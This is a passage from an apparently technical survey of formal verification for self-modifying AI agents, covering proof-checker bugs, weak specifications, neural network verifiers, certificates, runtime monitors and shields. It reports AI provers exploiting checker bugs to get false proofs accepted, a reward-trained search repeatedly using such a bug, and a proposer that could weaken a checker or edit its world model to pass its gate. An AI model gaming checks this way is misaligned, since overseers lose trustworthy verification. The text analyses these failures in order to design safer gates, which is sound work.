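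Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. According to Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of an independent checker called nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. A third checker had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied the relevant part of Lean's design. A second checker therefore helps most if different people write it from scratch and keep it up to date.

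Such bugs are harder to dismiss as rare when the proposer is good at finding them. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used one of these bugs to produce two different proofs of a contradiction.

A proposer can exploit a bug without intending to deceive. An older version of Lean sometimes reported success even though the kernel had never checked a complete proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover that seemed to solve 18 of 659 problems, but only 10 of its proofs passed an audit for this bug. With the same budget, a more elaborate search produced 11 more proofs that depended on the bug, while two other provers produced no proofs that relied on it.

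A bad heuristic can therefore do more than waste time if the checker has a bug. A proposer that guesses at random will hardly ever find a rare bug, but one that learns from the checker's verdicts may find it and use it repeatedly, because an accepted false proof earns the same reward as a real one. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a forum post about a bet, one participant expects this to happen as companies train more models on theorem proving.

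A proof checked by a perfect kernel still covers only what the theorem describes. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a test of a verified program for zip files, in which 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the program's own code. But kirancodes.me describes a memory error in the software that Lean programs run on, triggered by a 156-byte file, and a missing check in a part of the program that the proofs did not cover.

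### When the proof is about the wrong thing

A model that writes both the specification and the program can make the proof easy by writing a weak specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

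Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing system that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. On 164 small programming tasks, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement, and 94.7% stated no requirement on their result. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a requirement written directly into the program can be perfectly good, and that the original system relied on test cases. But the 99.1% acceptance rate is almost no evidence that the programs did the tasks correctly.

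In their own system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. Models show little sign of exploiting this gap deliberately. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found no systematic cheating in 303 logic problems when a model translated the problem and proved the result in one step. But a specification can still be wrong by accident, and the proof checker will not detect the error.

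In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a correct specification helps in repairing 500 reported faults in real software. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. When Claude Opus 4.8 received a correct formal specification, the share of faults it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the rest covered only part of the required behaviour.

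Some of their audit is easy to automate. A specification must reject the original faulty program, and it should also reject copies of the correct program with one small change, such as a < in place of a ≤. The robot could likewise check that the conditions on h reject the table with h(A) = 4.5. Such tests find requirements that are too weak, but they can't show that the specification covers everything people want. Ma and colleagues also had to rely on tests and reviews to match their formal models to the Python code.

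*Algebraic World Model* (2026) shows that a proof checker can reject invalid proofs and still miss other problems. Its Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid certificates for statements about games, but it took a separate audit to flag six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never apply. Neither the procedure nor the audit found the errors that the experimenters had put into the rules of the games, because the proofs about the wrong rules were valid.

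### Improvements without a proof

VeriContest contains only programs that had already been proved correct. A self-modifying agent has no guarantee that its candidates are correct, and even with a better prover, its gate will still reject some good ones for lack of a proof.

Many improvements also have no useful specification. Nobody has stated formally what makes one way of searching for proofs better than another across all future problems, so Li and colleagues had to compare their agents by score. The route planner is easier because its designers can separate the requirement that routes be optimal, which they check with a certificate, from the hope that the network makes the search faster, which they test. An agent can use this arrangement wherever a wrong guess about speed does no lasting harm.

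### Changing the checker

The simplest policy is to prevent the agent from changing the checker, as Li and colleagues do. But a checker that can never change keeps its bugs. In 2026, people fixed bugs in Lean's kernel after someone had broken it.

Milawa's rule would let an agent install a new checker if there is a proof that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject. The old checker has to verify that proof, so if it has a bug like those in Lean, a proposer could use the bug to "prove" that a much worse checker is safe.

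Adding a checker is less risky than replacing one. Suppose the gate accepts a certificate only if both the old checker and a new one accept it. Then even a badly written new checker can't cause a false acceptance, provided it can't interfere with the old one. The robot could adopt a bug fix this way without proof, because a fix of this kind only makes the checker reject more certificates. But if the new checker rejects everything, the robot can't improve further until somebody removes that checker. The arrangement also saves no time, since both checkers have to run.

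Someone eventually has to retire the old checker to gain speed. The Lean Kernel Arena compares replacements by running them on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. Its tests can include only known tricks, and the Collatz "disproof" used a new one. An agent could therefore be allowed to add checkers on its own, while people outside the system decide when to remove one.

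## Proving properties of learned components in an uncertain world

The robot's route planner can use an unverified network because a short check of the network's estimates keeps the routes optimal. A network that steers the wheels is harder to check because its output goes straight to the motors, nobody has a list of correct outputs, and the floor may be wetter than expected. The gate can require a proof about the network, or about the network and a model of the floor together. It can also leave the network unproved and verify a small program that overrides it.

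### What a network verifier proves

A network verifier takes a neural network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the condition, or to find an input whose output doesn't. Most of these networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Suppose a tiny network reads two sensors, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and sets the robot's speed in metres per second:

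y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The specification says that y must never exceed 2.5. The verifier can't try every input, so it uses *bound propagation*, which calculates limits layer by layer:

1. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and y is at most 4. This is too loose to prove anything.
2. For any s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) never rises above the straight line (s + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.
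3. This is still too loose, so the verifier *branches* on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2, so y is at most 2.
4. If the sum is not negative, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂, but the line for the second still allows y to reach 3. The verifier branches again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Now y is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and both are at most 2.

Three cases cover every input, and the speed stays at or below 2 in all of them.

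*Beta-CROWN* (2021) shows how to tighten the limits using the condition that defines a branch. In a branch where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the verifier may add β(x₁ + x₂) to its upper limit for any β ≥ 0. This never lowers the limit inside the branch, so the limit stays valid, and it reduces the values outside the branch that would otherwise have made the limit too loose. A poor choice of β wastes time but never produces a false proof, so the verifier can tune β by trial and error. It can also use a heuristic to choose where to branch next.

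### Why the exact question is hard

If the inputs to n ReLUs could each fall on either side of zero, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. Deciding whether some input breaks the condition is NP-complete, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-hard even for networks with one layer.

A claim that a bad input exists is easy to check. Once we know which ReLUs are at zero, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly check whether a matching bad input exists. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends this half of the result to all piecewise linear activation functions.

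The other half of the proof turns a satisfiability problem into a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems built in this way. One suitable encoding gives every yes-or-no variable an input between 0 and 1:

- For the condition "a or b or not c", the network calculates ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms.
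- For every input x, the network calculates x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms.

The formula can be satisfied exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

### What verifiers reached in 2026

These are worst cases, and verifiers have become much faster on networks people actually train. *Reluplex* (2017) presented an exact solver and tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu's 45 networks have 300 neurons each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the same 186 problems.

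The competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, up from 16 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branching, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 conditions and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that never branches solved 1,551. The winning team had proposed seven of the 24 sets, and proposers often chose problems to suit the time limits, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a new network.

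The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The problems for this network ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Another set of problems used vision transformers, which its proposers had shrunk to at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. These transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly.

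Most proofs about image networks are also local. They show that the classification of one particular photograph stays the same when every pixel changes by at most, say, 1/255 of its range, and they don't cover other photographs. Another set concerns networks that recognise indoor objects from a moving camera, which is close to what a warehouse robot needs, but its conditions cover camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs about every possible state are realistic for much smaller controllers. In one such set, the systems have two to six state variables and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

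The trade-off between accuracy and provability may matter more to a gate than network size. In one experiment, an image classifier trained to be easy to verify got 83.5% of test images right, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% against changes of 2/255. A wider version got 85.4% right, but the verifier certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. A gate that compared certified accuracy would reject the wider network even though it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images.

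Verifiers make mistakes too. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none on record, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers, so a proof that holds by a tiny margin may not apply to the running program. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring verifiers to output proofs, which a small trusted checker could then confirm.

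### Shorter proofs from an explanation of the network

A verifier that branches does not use any knowledge of why the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests whether this knowledge can shorten a proof. The experiments used small one-layer transformers that had learned to output the largest of K numbers. The goal was to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each network.

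Suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof might start from the explanation that the network attends mostly to the largest number. It could check the 4,096 pairs of a largest number and a rival, and bound what the other two numbers can contribute. It would count an input as correct only if the answer would still be right under the worst possible contribution, so the proven accuracy would be lower than the true one.

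A better explanation reduces this loss. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case limit. More faithful explanations give tighter limits and shorter proofs. A wrong explanation loosens the limit, but the limit still holds, so a gate could accept explanations from an untrusted proposer.

The main obstacle is what the paper calls *compounding structureless errors*. Trained weights contain small irregularities that no explanation covers. Suppose 100 parts of the network each shift the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 1.0. The paper suggests settling for estimates of the typical case, which heuristic estimators aim to provide. It used a toy task, and it describes its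 evidence that understanding shortens proofs as "preliminary".

### Certificates for a random world

Whether a steering network gets the robot to its charging station depends on the floor as well as the network. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, prove such claims with a *ranking supermartingale*. This is a function V that gives every state a number and meets two conditions:

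- V is never negative.
- Outside the target, V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average at each step: E[V(next state)] ≤ V(present state) − ε.

If V starts at 10 and loses at least 0.5 per step on average, the robot needs at most 20 steps on average to reach the target, because otherwise the expected value of V would fall below 0. The robot therefore eventually reaches the target with probability 1, and the verifier can prove this by checking only single steps.

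Suppose the robot is at most 4 metres from the station and moves 1 metre per step. It moves forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise slides back, except that a wall stops it from sliding beyond 4 metres. At 2 metres the floor is wet, and the probability of moving forward is only 0.5. The first candidate for V is simply the distance:

| Distance | First V | Average V after one step | Fall | Second V | Average V after one step | Fall |
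|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | **0** | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | – |

The first V fails at 2 metres, where the robot makes no progress on average, and the verifier returns this state as a counterexample. The learner then raises V there, so that moving forward lowers V by 2 and sliding back raises it by only 1. The second V passes with ε = 0.5, which proves that the robot needs an average of at most 6/0.5 = 12 steps starting from 4 metres. The true average is about 8.5.

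In practice, V is a neural network and the states form a continuum. The learner trains V on sampled states and on the counterexamples from earlier rounds. The verifier divides the space into cells and uses bounds on how quickly V can change to extend its checks to every point in a cell. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) does the same. The verifier also needs proven bounds on the average of V after a step, because estimating that average from random samples would give only a statistical guarantee.

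Lechner and colleagues applied the loop to two simulated control tasks with fixed steering networks. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) trains the steering network and V together, so a counterexample can change how the robot drives. If time runs out before verification succeeds, the method returns no controller.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) says that verifying after training limits the size of the systems such methods can handle. It instead builds proven bounds into training, and offers a more scalable version with a statistical guarantee.

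### When the floor changes

If the wet patch spreads to 3 metres, the average of the second V after one step from there is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, so V no longer falls on average. The robot would still reach the station, but the certificate no longer proves it.

Designers who know where the change is may be able to keep part of the guarantee. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) gives the example of a robot driving between two rooms of a warehouse with slippery floors. Its certificate C is at most 1 where the robot starts and decreases on average as it drives, so the probability that C ever reaches a value v is at most 1/v. Since C is at least 8.3 at the walls, the robot arrives without hitting one with probability at least 0.88.

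Then an obstacle appears in a third room. The lowest value of C in that room is about 3.3, so the robot enters it with probability at most 0.30. Even if the robot fails every time it enters, it completes the task with probability at least 0.70. This bound holds without retraining anything or knowing what the obstacle does. In some experiments, finding the bound took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate. The method fails if C is below 1 anywhere in the changed area.

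Often nobody knows that anything has changed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a monitor that observes the robot while it drives and bets against the certificate, much as the statistical gate bets on a candidate. In the paper's example, a robot approaches its target in small steps and slips back on a quarter of them. The monitor scores a slip as 0.75 and a forward step as −0.25, so the average score is 0 as long as the certificate's assumption holds. The monitor starts with $1 and raises an alarm if its bets bring that to $20, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

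If the robot begins to slip on 35% of its steps and the monitor always stakes 5% of its money, the money typically reaches $20 after about 640 steps. Giacobbe and colleagues' bound guarantees an alarm within about 4,800 steps with probability 95%. A delay that long may be acceptable for a robot that is only getting slower, but not for one that is about to hit somebody.

In their experiments, detection depended heavily on the fault. When a simulated building lost 12% of its heating, a monitor that gave more weight to similar past states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, typically after 732 observations, while a monitor that weighted all past observations equally never raised one. When a different controller lost 5% of its corrective force, every step violated the certificate, but each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. When the loss was 20%, every monitor raised an alarm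 in every run.

### Overruling an unverified network

A *shield* is a small program that blocks unsafe actions and lets the network choose among the rest. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classes shielding among the methods that let an agent learn from reward while formal constraints keep it safe.

Suppose the robot drives towards a pallet at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 2 m/s², accelerate at 1 m/s², and change its mind every half second. Before each decision, the shield calculates how much room the robot would need to carry out an action and then stop:

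- Braking at once takes 1 metre.
- Holding the speed for half a second and then braking takes 2 metres.
- Accelerating for half a second and then braking takes about 2.7 metres.

With 2.2 metres left, the shield permits the first two actions and blocks the third. After any permitted action, the robot still has enough room to stop, so by induction it never hits the pallet. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds even if the network has a trillion parameters or retrains itself every night.

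In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) derive such programs automatically from machine-checked proofs about moving vehicles. Their *controller monitor* is a shield. A second program, the *model monitor*, checks after every step whether the vehicle moved as the model predicted. Fulton and Platzer prove that a learning agent never enters an unsafe state as long as the model is accurate.

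They tested this on simulated cruise control, in which a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they tried the learned controllers from 12,848 starting positions:

| | Crashed | Lost the leading car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the car still failed to do its job from 96% of the positions. Ordinary learning without them did even worse, so the failures probably came from the simple learning method, not the monitors.

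When the model monitor detects a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's agent may take any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. When the distance between the cars had a 5% chance of jumping slightly at each step, 5 positions led to a crash, compared with 10,561 under ordinary learning. A variant rewarded the agent for returning to conditions the model describes. When the chance of a jump was 50%, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

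Designers could instead make the robot switch to a proven fallback, such as braking to a halt, but the fallback's proof also depends on assumptions. Suppose the robot starts braking with 1.1 metres left in which to stop, and oil on the floor halves its braking power. After half a second, the monitor measures a speed of 1.5 metres per second instead of the expected 1 and reports a mismatch. By then the robot has 0.2 metres left and needs 1.1 to stop.

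Fulton and Platzer also assume that the agent can observe the entire state. If the robot estimates its distance from the pallet with a camera and a neural network, the shield is only as reliable as that estimate, and the network becomes part of the trusted core after all.

### What each change obliges the agent to prove again

For a robot that retrains its steering network every night, the schemes differ most in how much of the old proof survives:

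| What the proof covers | After the network changes | After the world changes |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs | Verify the new network from the start | Nothing, unless inputs now fall outside the proven set |
| The network's accuracy, using an explanation | Recalculate the limit, and find a new explanation if the old one no longer fits | Recalculate if the mix of inputs has changed |
| The network and the floor, using V | Check V again, and retrain V if it fails | Check V again, or accept a lower guarantee |
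| The shield | Nothing | Prove the shield again if its assumptions no longer hold |

The agent can save some work by trying the old V first. The condition on V concerns single steps, so it stays proven wherever the new network acts exactly like the old one. But retraining usually changes the output slightly almost everywhere.

The shield clearly takes the least work of these options for an agent that modifies itself often, provided that the dangerous actions are easy to describe in terms of measurable quantities. No such description exists for recognising a person in a photograph. Before an agent replaces the shield itself, it needs a new proof, because the shield controls which actions it can take.

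### Guaranteed Safe AI and the fit between model and world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to build whole AI systems around guarantees of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, under the world model, the system meets the specification. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as developers of critical infrastructure do.

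The main objection is that such a proof covers the model and the specification but not how well they fit the world. On an oily floor, the robot hits the pallet even though the shield's proof is valid. The designers need a few numbers about wheels and brakes for a robot in an aisle, but for a system that gives medical advice or writes software for others, they would need a model of how people respond to its output and a definition of harm that a verifier could use.

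One response is to use more cautious assumptions in the model. If the designers assume only that braking is between 1 and 2 m/s², the proof also covers the oily floor, but the robot needs 3 metres of clear space ahead instead of 2 to hold its speed for another half second. Each possibility added to the model rules out more actions, and if the model allows anything to happen, no action can be proved safe. According to the proposal, we can expect guaranteed systems to remain competitive with others. The cruise control results don't contradict this, but the drop in certified accuracy for the wider image classifier suggests that remaining competitive will be difficult for systems that use learned perception.

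Tests also rely on assumptions about the world, but a proof lists its assumptions, so a monitor can check those about measurable quantities, like braking. This is a good defence of proofs about vehicles and machines, but it is much weaker for assumptions about people, which a monitor may be able to check only after the harm has occurred, if at all. The demand that developers bear the burden of proof doesn't depend on formal proof, and could stand even if the evidence were partly statistical.

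A self-modifying agent has to protect the world model as well as the gate. If the proposer may edit the model, it can delete wet floors from it and then prove almost any steering network safe. But a model that nobody may edit becomes outdated. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* offers a compromise called *verification-preserving model updates*, which change a model and its safety conditions together in ways that keep the proof valid. The agent uses its observations to select an accurate model from the ones these updates can produce. It can learn that the floor is slippery without losing its proof, but only if one of the permitted updates describes a slippery floor.
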